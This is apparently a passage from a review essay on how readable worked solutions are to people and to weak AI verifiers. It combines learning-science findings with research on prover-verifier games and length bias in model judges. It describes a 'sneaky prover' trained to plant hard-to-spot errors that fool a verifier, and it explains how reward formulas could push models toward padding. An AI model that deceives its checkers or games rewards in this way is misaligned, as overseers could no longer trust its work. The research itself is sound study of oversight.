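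This account takes much longer to read than the formula takes to verify, and it requires more background. A reader who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was false would be better off with the formula. Writing out the determinant in smaller steps would have made each step easier for a weak verifier to check, but it wouldn't have replaced Tao's explanation, because the cancellation would still be unexplained.

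Explanations can also be partial. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that AI systems generally don't explain their answers. They use some simple properties to explain which combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the formula, but leave their coefficients as an open problem.

### Which learners gain from looking for errors?

Checking a solution means looking for errors, and psychologists have studied whether that is a good way to learn. They give students worked examples that contain at least one wrong step, and often ask them to find, explain or correct it. One argument in favour is that students can accept a correct step without thinking, but have to think about the rules to explain why a step is wrong. The argument against is that working with errors takes working memory that beginners don't have to spare.

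In an influential 2007 study, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl gave students worked examples of probability problems, some of which contained errors. Students who already knew a fair amount learned more when half their examples contained errors, while those who knew little learned more when all of them were correct. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016) report in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* that the advanced students gained on problems very unlike the ones they had studied. Highlighting the errors helped novices significantly but made no difference to the advanced students.

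Later studies mostly point the same way, though not all of them do. Wesenberg and colleagues describe three:

| Study | Who gained from examples with errors | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Heemsoth and Heinze, 2014 (fractions, age about 12) | Pupils who knew most; those who knew least did better with correct examples | Compared only the top and bottom quarters; an analysis of all pupils found no reliable pattern |
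| Barbieri and Booth, 2016 (algebra) | Students who knew less | The comparison group mixed correct examples with ordinary problem solving |
| Beege and colleagues, 2021 (programming) | Students who knew more; no effect on the rest | |

The average benefit is small. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers and found a gain of 0.136 standard deviations over correct examples or problem solving. The gain was larger when students got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture. (In the earlier version of their analysis, the type of example made no reliable difference, so this result may not be very stable.)

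Feedback may explain some of the successes of examples with errors. *To err is human to explain and correct is divine* reports an experiment in which students explained and corrected errors in online exercises, and the program told them whether they were right. They did better on a later test than students who had solved problems, also with feedback. Each group had more than 100 students. But *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* describes a fractions tutor for undergraduates in which adding examples with errors made no significant difference.

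Students may also ignore the errors if they don't have to respond to them. Wesenberg and colleagues gave 83 university students correct and incorrect examples of an unusual method of arithmetic, but didn't require them to write corrections. The students spent about 40 per cent less time on the incorrect examples, although finding an error ought to take longer. The order of the correct and incorrect examples made no difference to test scores.

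Even young children can learn from a faulty procedure if somebody points out the fault. Stone, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning*, showed 201 children aged four to six two videos of a person sharing eight toy frogs with a stuffed panda. The person took turns properly in one video and skipped turns in the other, but the shares came out equal both times. Some children had to explain what had gone right, some had to explain what had gone wrong, and the rest only named the colour of the people's shirts. Both groups that gave explanations were then better at sharing toys equally, and the youngest children gained most, on the hardest tasks.

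In the verifier's training, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. By that standard, both ways of sharing the frogs are correct. The children who talked about how the person had shared the toys did better than those who talked about the result, although the first group may have understood more to begin with.

People who check model-written solutions rarely get the help that made examples with errors useful to learners. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had plenty of practice looking for errors, but they worked under time pressure, without feedback or marks showing where the errors were. A beginner would probably learn little under those conditions. The sneaky prover also learns to write errors that are hard to notice, whereas novices in Große and Renkl's study needed errors that stood out.

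Practice at finding errors may mainly make people better at finding errors. Chen and colleagues taught students to write database queries using either correct examples only or a mix of correct and incorrect ones. Novices who saw incorrect examples raised their scores for correcting faulty queries from 39 to 88 per cent, while the other novices went from 42 to 57. Overall test scores didn't differ reliably. Each group had only six novices, and more than half of the original participants had dropped out, so this is weak evidence at best.

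A small study of secondary-school pupils shows how far apart the two skills can be. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, asked 16 pupils at a selective school in Shanghai to think aloud while they looked for logical errors in three solutions. One solution is an attempt to find the smallest value of $1/x+2/y$ for positive numbers $x$ and $y$ that add up to 1. It combines two true inequalities to get $4\sqrt2$, or about 5.66. But the first becomes an equality only when $x=y$, and the second only when $y=2x$, so the expression never gets that low. The true minimum is about 5.83.

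All eight pupils with high mathematical ability found the flaw and wrote a correct solution. Of the eight with average ability, five found the flaw, but only two could then solve the problem. In a study like Kirchner and colleagues', all five could have scored full marks by answering "false".

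## Are the steps small enough to hold in mind?

Developers who want checkable text and teachers who write for beginners both have reason to favour small steps, but they mean slightly different things by "step". A weak verifier does best when each line contains one operation and everything needed to check it. Psychologists who study how to divide explanations use segments, meaningful parts that may contain several calculations or none, and most of the evidence that small parts help people is about segments.

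### The segmenting effect

People learn better from material divided into meaningful parts that they take at their own pace, a finding known as the segmenting effect. Mayer and Chandler (2001), in *When learning is just a click away*, showed students a 140-second narrated animation about how lightning forms. One version was divided into 16 parts, each about a sentence long, and stopped after each part until the student clicked a button.

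In the second experiment, one group watched the segmented version twice and the other watched the continuous version twice. The two groups remembered the explanation about equally well, but the segmented group was better at using it to answer new questions. The difference was more than one standard deviation, according to *Applying the segmenting principle to online geography slideshow lessons* (Mayer, Howarth and colleagues, 2017). The segmented group, which controlled the pace, didn't report significantly less mental effort, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about load.

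Later estimates are smaller. Mayer and Howarth's team cites a 2014 review in which segmented lessons did better in all ten published comparisons, with a median gain of 0.79 standard deviations. In 2019, Günter Daniel Rey and colleagues combined 56 studies with 7,713 participants. Cavanagh and Kiersch (2022), in *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*, give the results:

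| Outcome | Comparisons | Effect of segmenting (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the material | 67 | 0.32 better | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| Using it on new problems | 56 | 0.36 better | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Cognitive load | 20 | 0.23 lower | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Learning time | 19 | 0.92 longer | 0.20 to 1.64 |

(The first effect appears in print as 0.032, but the interval shows that it must be 0.32.) If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a segmented lesson does better on new problems than about 64 per cent of students with a continuous one. The reduction in load is smaller and rests on far fewer comparisons. The effect on time is by far the largest, so segments may help mainly because people spend longer on them.

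### More time, or a clearer structure?

Spanjers, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of How Segmentation of Dynamic Visualizations Optimizes Students' Learning*, give two explanations for why segmentation can help students learn, and both could be true. First, narration disappears as it plays, so learners have to remember one sentence while the next arrives, and a pause lets them finish with the first. Second, people mentally divide a procedure into parts as they follow it, and ready-made boundaries save them the work of finding those parts.

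In Mayer and Chandler's first experiment, both groups saw the segmented version once and the continuous version once, in opposite orders. The students who started with the segmented version did better on new questions, so the total opportunity to pause can't fully explain the benefit. Segments apparently help most when the material is still unfamiliar. But this could be due to either the time to pause or the boundaries between segments, because a beginner needs both.

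In *Explaining the segmentation effect in learning from animations*, Spanjers, van Gog and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the effects of pauses and visual cues. They gave 161 secondary-school students animations about probability. The animations either ran continuously, paused between parts, briefly darkened the screen between parts, or both paused and darkened. The researchers concluded that pauses and visual cues both contribute to the segmentation effect, in different ways.

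This distinction determines how much of the effect carries over to written solutions. Text stays on the page and readers can pause wherever they like, so if segments helped only by giving people time, dividing up a text would achieve nothing.

### Written solutions

The effect of segmenting does seem weaker for text. Mayer, Howarth and their co-authors cite two experiments in which segmenting helped more with spoken words than with printed ones.

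The most relevant experiment on written solutions is in *Segmentation of Worked Examples* (Spanjers, Van Gog and Van Merrienboer, 2012). Fifty-two Dutch students, mostly aged 14 or 15, studied four written solutions to probability problems. In one problem, an instructor hands out five helmets of different colours at random, and the student has to find the chance of getting the blue one while a friend gets the green one. One group read continuous text. Another read the same text with blank lines between its parts: the story, whether order matters, whether the helmets go back, and then the calculations. A third group got the continuous text and had to mark the boundaries themselves.

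| Average | Continuous text | Blank lines | Students marked the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score before (out of 12) | 4.11 | 5.06 | 4.18 |
| Test score after (out of 12) | 5.50 | 6.18 | 5.29 |
| Effort while studying (1 to 9) | 4.33 | 3.22 | 5.67 |

The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they learned. Students who had blank lines reported about one point less effort than those with continuous text, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers take this as support for the structure explanation, since blank lines don't force anyone to pause. But the group with blank lines also started almost a point ahead on the test, and students who know more tend to find examples easier. With 17 or 18 students per group, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the layout. The result still agrees with an earlier experiment by Spanjers, Wouters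 and colleagues (2011), which used the same explanations in narrated animations. Students with little prior knowledge reached the same scores with less effort when the animations came in segments.

Two other studies found that dividing written material improved learning, although neither measured load. Catrambone put a group of steps on its own line, and Florax and Ploetzner divided a text that accompanied a picture.

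Mayer, Howarth and colleagues' own experiment had 196 college students and used slides, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. The lesson showed how to use mapping software to find which car parks lie within a certain distance of a dormitory. Some students saw each slide all at once. Others pressed a key to add one part at a time, usually an illustration with a few lines of text. Both groups did badly on new questions, but the students who added parts one at a time scored 1.72 out of 6, compared with 1.40 for the others, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. They also spent about a minute longer on a lesson of roughly nine minutes. Adjusting for time reduced the difference only to 0.31, so the extra time probably wasn't the main reason for the gain.

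A chatbot's solution is usually on the screen in full, so it is more like the text with blank lines than the slides that appeared in parts. Dividing up such text probably saves a beginner a little effort, but there is only weak evidence that it helps them learn more.

### Why a weak verifier should favour small steps

A small verifier has trouble with steps that the text leaves out, so training should push the prover towards writing one operation per line. Separate lines also keep the verifier's mistakes from spreading. If it misjudges 144 − 110 = 34, it can still check the next line, because that line starts from the 34 on the page rather than the verifier's own result.

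Checking lines one at a time catches only some errors. When the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, it could have written 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 × 5 = 75, both correct. A reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake, however small the steps are.

Whether training makes the steps smaller is less certain. Kirchner and colleagues enforced no structure on the solutions and say that legibility emerged from the training. They print three of the helpful prover's solutions from different rounds and call them "legible and well structured", but that describes only those three samples. Step length isn't among the main results they list.

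Other published samples are mixed. The later solution about Shawna's father gained an unnecessary step, while Kim and Lee's translator dropped an addition that the reader needed. Anyone with the full set of solutions could fairly easily check how step size changed by counting the operations per line in each round.

Developers can also tell a model where to divide a problem. Kirchner and colleagues contrast their approach with task decomposition, in which a model splits a problem into smaller tasks, and cite 2024 research by Wen and colleagues as an example. A long computer program would be split into parts with separate jobs, so that a person could check one part without following the rest. These parts are closer to what psychologists call segments than lines with one operation each are, but no rule in the prover-verifier game favours them.

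### One line, three steps or eleven

The whole pencil solution fits into one expression:

$$(6\times 24-5\times 22)\div 2=17$$

The one-line version has the same 13 elements as the four-step version, but three of them (144, 110 and 34) are missing from the page. A reader doesn't have to hold all 13 at once. They can work out 144, remember it while multiplying 5 by 22, and then subtract, which means holding at most about five things, plus their place in the expression. The bigger problem is that they have to work out the three missing numbers themselves and can't check their work against the text until they reach 17.

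Here is a version in three steps:

1. 6 × 24 = 144 pencils in all
2. 144 − 5 × 22 = 34 pencils left over
3. 34 ÷ 2 = 17 pencils for each club

The second step has seven elements that depend on one another: the total, the pencils per pupil, the pupils, the number given away, the remainder and two operations. A different three-step version could put both multiplications on the first line and leave the subtraction for the second. Its first line would have eight elements, but in two separate groups of four, and a reader can finish one group before starting the other. The reader would then have to combine only four elements at a time instead of seven, in the same number of lines.

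It is also possible to cut the solution much more finely:

1. 6 × 20 = 120
2. 6 × 4 = 24
3. 120 + 24 = 144
4. 5 × 20 = 100
5. 5 × 2 = 10
6. 100 + 10 = 110
7. 144 − 100 = 44
8. 44 − 10 = 34
9. 30 ÷ 2 = 15
10. 4 ÷ 2 = 2
11. 15 + 2 = 17

| Version | Lines | Most elements to combine in one line | Results missing from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expression | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Three steps, as written above | 3 | 7 | 1 |
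| Three steps, both multiplications on the first line | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Four steps | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Eleven steps | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Splitting the steps further makes the arithmetic easier, but each line still has two inputs, an operation and a result, so a reader has no fewer things to combine at each step than in the four-step version. The extra steps also hide the plan, so a reader could confirm all eleven lines and still be unable to explain how the solution works. The 24 in the second line is 6 × 4 and has nothing to do with the 24 pencils in a box. The 44 is the number of pencils left after 20 of the 22 pupils have received theirs, which is of no interest in itself, and the 110 never appears again.

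To recover the plan, they would have to sort the lines back into pencils bought, pencils given away, pencils left over and each club's share. The Dutch experiment suggests that this kind of sorting takes effort, since the students who marked the parts themselves reported the most effort and learned no more than the others. (Placing the markers was an extra task in itself, so the comparison is loose.)

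A small verifier might well give the eleven-line version a high score, because 6 × 20 is easier to check than 6 × 24 and the reward doesn't penalise length. A child who can't yet multiply 6 by 24 might also need those lines, ideally with headings to show what they are for. Psychologists can't say in general how small the steps should be. Cavanagh and Kiersch describe the best length for a segment as an open question, even for video lessons. The paper on the Dutch experiment suggests comparing pauses at meaningful points in an animation with pauses at random points. A similar comparison with written solutions would show how much a badly placed break hinders the reader.

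### The same steps on a different screen

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (October 2025), Runtao Zhou and colleagues tested whether a solution's on-screen format affects how well people check it. They analysed results from 125 students at two American universities, each of whom checked ten solutions to primary-school problems in one of four formats. The students had no time limit and had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

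The standard format was ordinary text. The interactive text showed one step at a time, the program-like format showed each step as a line of simplified code, and the graph showed numbers as boxes joined by arrows.

| Format | Correct verdicts (%) | Found the wrong step (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
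| Program-like | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

People were reliably more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with standard text on both measures, but the accuracy of their verdicts didn't differ reliably among the three. No two formats differed reliably in time, and the differences were small compared with the variation between people.

The verdicts are difficult to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Anyone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 per cent, more than any of the groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people out. The figures for finding the wrong step are more useful, since nobody can get those right just by rejecting everything. The paper also gives the same overall test result for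 verdicts, finding the error and time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The comparisons between individual formats have their own figures and still favour the interactive formats.

These results don't directly show that small steps help people check, because every format presented the same underlying steps, between four and seven per solution. The formats differed in how they displayed those steps. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the important numbers, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. The program-like format and the graph also replaced much of the prose with code or a diagram. Since the interactive text kept its explanation in words and still beat the standard version, the screen features probably account for a good part of the gain. But the researchers introduced those features together,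 so the results don't show which of them mattered.

Revealing the solution one step at a time may not have been essential. The program-like format was the only interactive one that didn't do this, and its readers did about as well as those with the interactive text. This is weak evidence, because the two formats also differed in wording. The students also already knew the arithmetic, and beginners might gain more from seeing a single step at a time. To test whether smaller steps help, researchers would need to keep the screen the same and vary only where they divide the solution.

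## Does spelling everything out help people or burden them?

Breaking a solution into smaller steps makes it longer, as does adding reasons, definitions and reminders. Weak models often do better with the extra text, but people may not, because they sometimes learn less when a lesson includes material they don't need.

### The redundancy effect

Students can learn less when a text repeats what a diagram already shows. Psychologists call this the redundancy effect, and Paul Chandler and John Sweller described it in 1991. One of their diagrams showed how blood flows through the heart and lungs. Students who saw only the diagram learned more than those who also read a description of the same flow.

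Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1999), in *Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction*, tested whether the same thing happens with speech and writing. They gave 34 apprentices in Sydney a computer lesson about solder, built around an animated diagram of the temperatures at which different mixtures of tin and lead are solid, soft or liquid. Everyone saw the same diagram, but 11 people heard the explanations, 11 read them on the screen, and 12 heard and read the same words at once.

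The apprentices then rated how hard the lesson was to understand, from 1 to 7. They had a minute to find six faults in an altered copy of the diagram, and they answered five multiple-choice questions.

The people who only heard the explanations did best. Those who heard and read them did reliably worse on both tests and rated the lesson as harder. Those who only read them also did reliably worse on both tests than the listeners, but the paper reports no reliable difference between reading alone and reading while listening. Going by the paper's test statistics, the lesson's format accounts for about a third of the variation in scores on the questions and a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

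Kalyuga and colleagues explain the harm as extraneous load. A learner who gets the same explanation twice has to connect both versions with the diagram and with each other, but gains no new information. *When redundant on-screen text in multimedia technical instruction can interfere with learning* describes later experiments with 25 apprentices, who did better and reported less load when they heard and read an explanation at different times than when they did both at once. A repeated sentence in a written solution also comes at a different time from the original, so it may do less harm than the solder experiment suggests.

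### Duplicates, unneeded detail and wordiness

Not all extra text is redundant in this sense. According to *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning* (Kalyuga, 2011), the effect arises when people could understand each source of information on its own. A caption explaining a graph's curves is not redundant if the graph makes no sense without it.

In the pencil problem, a drawing of six boxes with 24 pencils in each would duplicate the line 6 × 24 = 144. A paragraph on what multiplication means would add something new, but most twelve-year-olds wouldn't need it. A sentence such as "Let us now carefully proceed to work out the total" would add no information.

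These additions probably burden readers in different ways. Someone who reads duplicated information has to compare the two versions to find out that they agree. Unneeded detail gives readers new elements to process, and whether it is unneeded depends on what they already know. Empty sentences mostly take time. Practised readers can skip them, but beginners may not know which ones are safe to skip.

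The experiments above are about duplicates, so they don't show that long text is bad in general. Separately, *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies, reports robust benefits from removing interesting but irrelevant details. It also reports that good design matters more for complex material, and more in lectures than on websites, where people set their own pace. A written four-line solution is simple, and people read it at their own pace, so a little redundancy probably burdens them less there than in a narrated animation.

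### When repetition helps

Repetition can also help. *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Adesope and Nesbit, 2012) combined 57 studies and found that people learned more on average from speech with written text than from speech alone. The advantage appeared when learners knew little about the subject, when they couldn't control the pace, and when there were no pictures. The apprentices in Sydney knew little about solder, but they controlled the pace and had a diagram, which may be why the written text didn't help them.

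Much of the benefit came from lessons that showed only key terms from the narration, which worked better than showing every word. Yue, Bjork and Bjork (2013) also distinguish text identical to the narration, which appears to impair learning, from text that shortens the narration or picks out a few terms. Combining speech and written text made no difference on average compared with written text alone.

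Key terms probably help people remember what they have just heard, so repetition helps less in a written solution. A brief label like "34 pencils left over" is closer to a key term than to a full repeat, and it also shows what the number means.

### Measuring whether a weak model can use the text

In a March 2026 paper, since revised, Roytburg and colleagues studied length using models as readers. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They cut off correct traces at many points and recorded how often a weak model could finish them correctly. Their two main weak models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.

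Transfer utility is the average success rate over all the cut-off points:

$$\text{transfer utility}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of cut-off points (2, 4 and so on up to 100 per cent of the trace), and $|X|$ is the number of points. The term $\mu(x)$ is the share of attempts that succeed when the weak models are given the first $x$ per cent.

Suppose a weak model gets the beginnings of three solutions to the pencil problem, with only four cut-off points. These success rates are invented:

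| Share of the solution shown | Four clear steps | Vague plan, answer at the end | Answer in the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Transfer utility** | **0.75** | **0.40** | **1.00** |

The four clear steps score higher than the vague plan because the weak model can use each result as it appears. But the solution that opens with "17" gets a perfect score, because the weak model only has to copy the number.

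Roytburg and colleagues checked how much this mattered. In about 16 per cent of the correct mathematics traces, the answer appeared in the first half. When they left out every beginning that contained the answer, the rankings stayed broadly similar, except that the model Kimi K2 fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science.

### Longer traces help weak models more

The researchers compared the models mainly through rank correlations, which are +1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Trace length and transfer utility correlated at +0.68, so models with longer traces tended to be more useful to the weak models. Accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh on transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth on accuracy and second on transfer utility, with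 traces that averaged 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemma-3-12B had the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh on transfer utility.

Long traces have a built-in advantage on this measure because the cut-off points are percentages, so the weak model gets more text from a long trace at each one. The first tenth of an average mathematics trace from OpenReasoning-32B has about 450 tokens, which is more than three-quarters of a whole trace from GPT-OSS-120B. Rankings statistically adjusted for length had a correlation of +0.73 with the original rankings across all tasks, but only +0.41 in mathematics, so much of the mathematics ranking may reflect how much the models wrote.

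The weak models seem to have benefited mostly from things other than repetition in the long traces, such as steps that the short ones left out. The researchers counted a sentence as redundant if another program found it almost identical in meaning to an earlier one. By that measure, 27 per cent of the sentences in Kimi K2's mathematics traces were redundant, compared with less than 5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's overall rankings imply a correlation of about 0.6 between repetitiveness and transfer utility. But longer traces also contain more repetition, and adjusting for length reduces the correlation to about 0.2, which is a rough estimate because it is based on only 12 models.

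### What happens when the weak model has to check

Finishing a solution is different from judging it, so Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether the reasoning in whole traces was correct. They made some of the wrong traces by having Gemini 2.5 Pro insert an error into a correct trace and carry it through to the final answer. They calculated each checker's precision, the share of the traces it flagged as wrong that really were wrong.

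For the checker with 3.8 billion parameters, precision in mathematics had a rank correlation of +0.90 with transfer utility, and +0.84 after adjusting for length. A rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences between models are. Precision was at least 86 per cent for all 11 models in this comparison and reached 100 per cent for Kimi K2.

The differences were larger for errors that the models had made on their own. The checker caught 81 per cent of DeepSeek R1's wrong mathematics traces and 73 per cent of Kimi K2's, but only 35 per cent of those from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model.

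The results don't hold for every checker or subject. The checker with 1 billion parameters did worse than chance on the inserted errors, and it performed worse overall for models with higher transfer utility (a correlation of −0.61). On the science questions, the correlation between the larger checker's precision and transfer utility was +0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after adjusting for length. All the checkers did little better than guessing on these questions. More steps help a checker only if it can judge each of them, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest that science questions depend on facts that a weak model doesn't know and can't work out from the trace.

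### Do people and weak models want opposite things?

The concise traces in this study tended to help weak models less, while the redundancy effect suggests that long traces would burden people. DeepSeek R1's traces appear to both help weak models and burden people. R1 ranked third of the 12 models on transfer utility, and people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues rated its traces as more demanding than three alternatives. But those people read answers to questions about careers, not mathematics or logic, so the comparison is only suggestive.

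Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, which they list as a limitation. They state that wordy traces increase cognitive load for people, citing a 1999 paper by Kalyuga and colleagues among other sources. That paper's experiment, on soldering, compared explanations that people heard, read, or heard and read at the same time. It didn't compare a long text with a short one, so it supports the statement only indirectly.

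The clearest burden of long traces for people is the time it takes to read them. R1's mathematics traces averaged about 3,500 tokens, or roughly 2,600 words of ordinary English. At four words a second, that would take 11 minutes to read, compared with under two minutes for a trace from GPT-OSS-120B.

The short trace may still be worse for a beginner. The redundancy effect is only a reason to remove what the reader doesn't need. If the two-minute version skips an inference the reader can't make, they may spend longer trying to fill the gap than they would have spent on the full version. Weak models and human beginners may therefore benefit from the same added steps, and the repetition around those steps may burden only the people.

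Researchers could test this by taking one long trace and making two shorter versions of equal length. One would leave out only repeated sentences, and the other would leave out some necessary steps. If people and weak models both need the steps but repetition burdens only people, people should do best with the version without repetition, and weak models should do about as well with it as with the full trace.

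### Model judges and longer answers

A developer who trains a model against another model's scores also has to consider that many scoring models give longer text higher scores just for its length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared summaries of 200 articles. When a judge had a clear preference, it chose the longer summary about 74 per cent of the time, though the summaries it chose were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

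The longer summaries may also have been better. People, like model judges, tend to prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 17.3 per cent for model judges and 12.9 per cent for people. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier research on the cause. One group of researchers attributed the advantage of longer answers mainly to the extra information in them. Another found that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

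*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates useful length from filler. When one answer was a cut-off version of the other, all five judges chose the complete one 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When the longer answer contained filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked it down, but the other three judges favoured the longer answer regardless of content.

Real information can mislead a judge as well. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. They tended to favour the more informative answer, which was the worse one in 32 per cent of the original pairs. Their accuracy across all the original pairs was above 65 per cent, but it fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to half.

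The closest evidence to the prover-verifier game comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), because it uses primary-school mathematics. The researchers tested five reward models, which are models that score answers during training. They had solutions rewritten to be at least two or three times as long with the same final answer, and measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one:

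| Reward model | Correct solution was concise (%) | Correct solution was verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

Of the five scorers, only DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was the verbose one. After the researchers suppressed its sensitivity to length, it chose correctly less than half the time whether the correct solution was verbose or concise, so it had apparently been relying on length alone. The other four, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, did better when the correct solution was concise. A small scorer therefore doesn't necessarily rate padded solutions higher, at least in this kind of mathematics.

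A scorer that ignores padding may still not reward useful steps. Roytburg and colleagues compared the scores of three reward models with transfer utility, using only problems that all 12 models had solved, and found correlations close to zero. Training a model against such scores would do little to encourage text that a weaker reader could use.

### How training could turn a small bias into padding

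The main reward used by Kirchner and colleagues could amplify even a slight preference for length. Suppose the helpful prover writes four correct, equally clear solutions to the pencil problem, with 4, 5, 5 and 10 lines, and the verifier adds 0.1 to its score for each line. Subtracting the average score leaves −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The reward formula gives −1 to every solution that isn't above average, so the three shorter ones each get −1 and the longest gets 0.4. The longest solution's reward is therefore 1.4 higher than the others', although its score was at most 0.6 higher.

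The verifier could learn a bias toward length from its training data if correct solutions are longer than incorrect ones. The game partly protects against this because the sneaky prover can also write long solutions. Once the next verifier trains on those, length no longer distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the verifier is less likely to learn to reward it. This reduces the incentive to add more text but doesn't remove existing padding.

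### Two longer solutions to the pencil problem

Here is the pencil solution with some useful detail:

1. The school bought 6 boxes with 24 pencils in each: 6 × 24 = 144 pencils.
2. Each of the 22 pupils got 5 pencils: 5 × 22 = 110 pencils.
3. The clubs share whatever the pupils didn't get, so subtract: 144 − 110 = 34 pencils.
4. There are 2 clubs with equal shares: 34 ÷ 2 = 17 pencils each.
5. Check: 17 + 17 + 110 = 144, so no pencil is missing.

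And here it is with useless repetition:

1. First, let us find the total number of pencils. The total number of pencils is 6 × 24 = 144. So there are 144 pencils in total.
2. Next, let us find the number given to the pupils. The number given to the pupils is 5 × 22 = 110. So the pupils got 110 pencils.
3. Next, let us find the number left over. The number left over is 144 − 110 = 34. So 34 pencils are left over.
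4. Finally, let us find each club's share. Each club's share is 34 ÷ 2 = 17. So each club gets 17 pencils.

The second version is longer than the first but adds almost nothing to the original four steps. Its announcements look a little like Catrambone's labels, but each covers a single sum and names a quantity that the next sentence repeats. The reader still has to work out why the third step is a subtraction.

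A verifier that predicts correctness should reward an addition only if it is harder to include in a wrong solution than in a right one. The faulty version has 144 − 110 = 44 and gives each club 22 pencils. The sneaky prover could add "So 44 pencils are left over" without making the text read less smoothly. But the check in the fifth line would become 22 + 22 + 110 = 144, which is false. The prover would have to leave out the check or risk the verifier catching this second error.

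| Addition | Use to a beginner | Could a wrong solution include it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Where each number comes from | Connects the sum with the story | Not if it uses the wrong number |
| The reason for subtracting | Explains the choice of step | Yes if only the arithmetic is wrong; no if it adds instead |
| The check at the end | Confirms the answer but not the method | No |
| A result stated twice | Almost none | Yes, with the wrong result |
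| "In problems like this, find what is left and then share it out" | May help with the next problem | Yes |

A verifier could therefore learn to score solutions higher for including the check and, in some cases, the first two additions. It has no good basis for distinguishing the repeated result from the general advice in the last row, although only the advice would help a pupil with the problem about bottles and crates. Developers could discourage padding by subtracting a little reward for every word, but that would push the prover to drop the advice as well as the repetition.

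## Does the text keep together what must be read together?

Repeating a number is useful if the reader would otherwise have to go back for it. The third line of the pencil solution requires the 144 from the first line, which readers can find at a glance because the text is so short. In a solution of several pages, they may have to search for the number while keeping the current step in mind. Psychologists have studied this extra effort since the 1980s, mostly with diagrams.

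### A problem with geometry

Worked examples did well in early experiments on algebra but not on geometry. Rohani Tarmizi and John Sweller traced the problem to the layout in 1988, as Roodenrys and colleagues (2012) recount. A geometry example usually has a diagram with the solution underneath, and neither makes sense without the other. To follow a step such as "angle ABD is 180° minus angle DBC", a pupil has to find both angles in the diagram, remember where they are and return to the text.

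Learning suffers when information that must be combined is separated in space or time, a finding known as the split-attention effect. When the steps of a geometry solution are printed apart from the diagram, readers have to search for the angles and match them to each step. Writing each step into the diagram, next to the angles it concerns, remedies this. Cognitive load theory counts the searching and matching as extraneous load, since the geometry is the same in both layouts.

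Chandler and Sweller (1992), in *The split-attention effect as a factor in the design of instruction*, tested the idea on other material. In their first experiment, trainees in an ordinary course on a programming language for engineering did better when the text was built into the diagrams. The second experiment used no diagrams, only research reports in psychology and education, which by convention put passages that refer to each other in different sections. Students who read an integrated version spent less time on it and scored higher on the test questions.

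### How large is the effect, and when does it occur?

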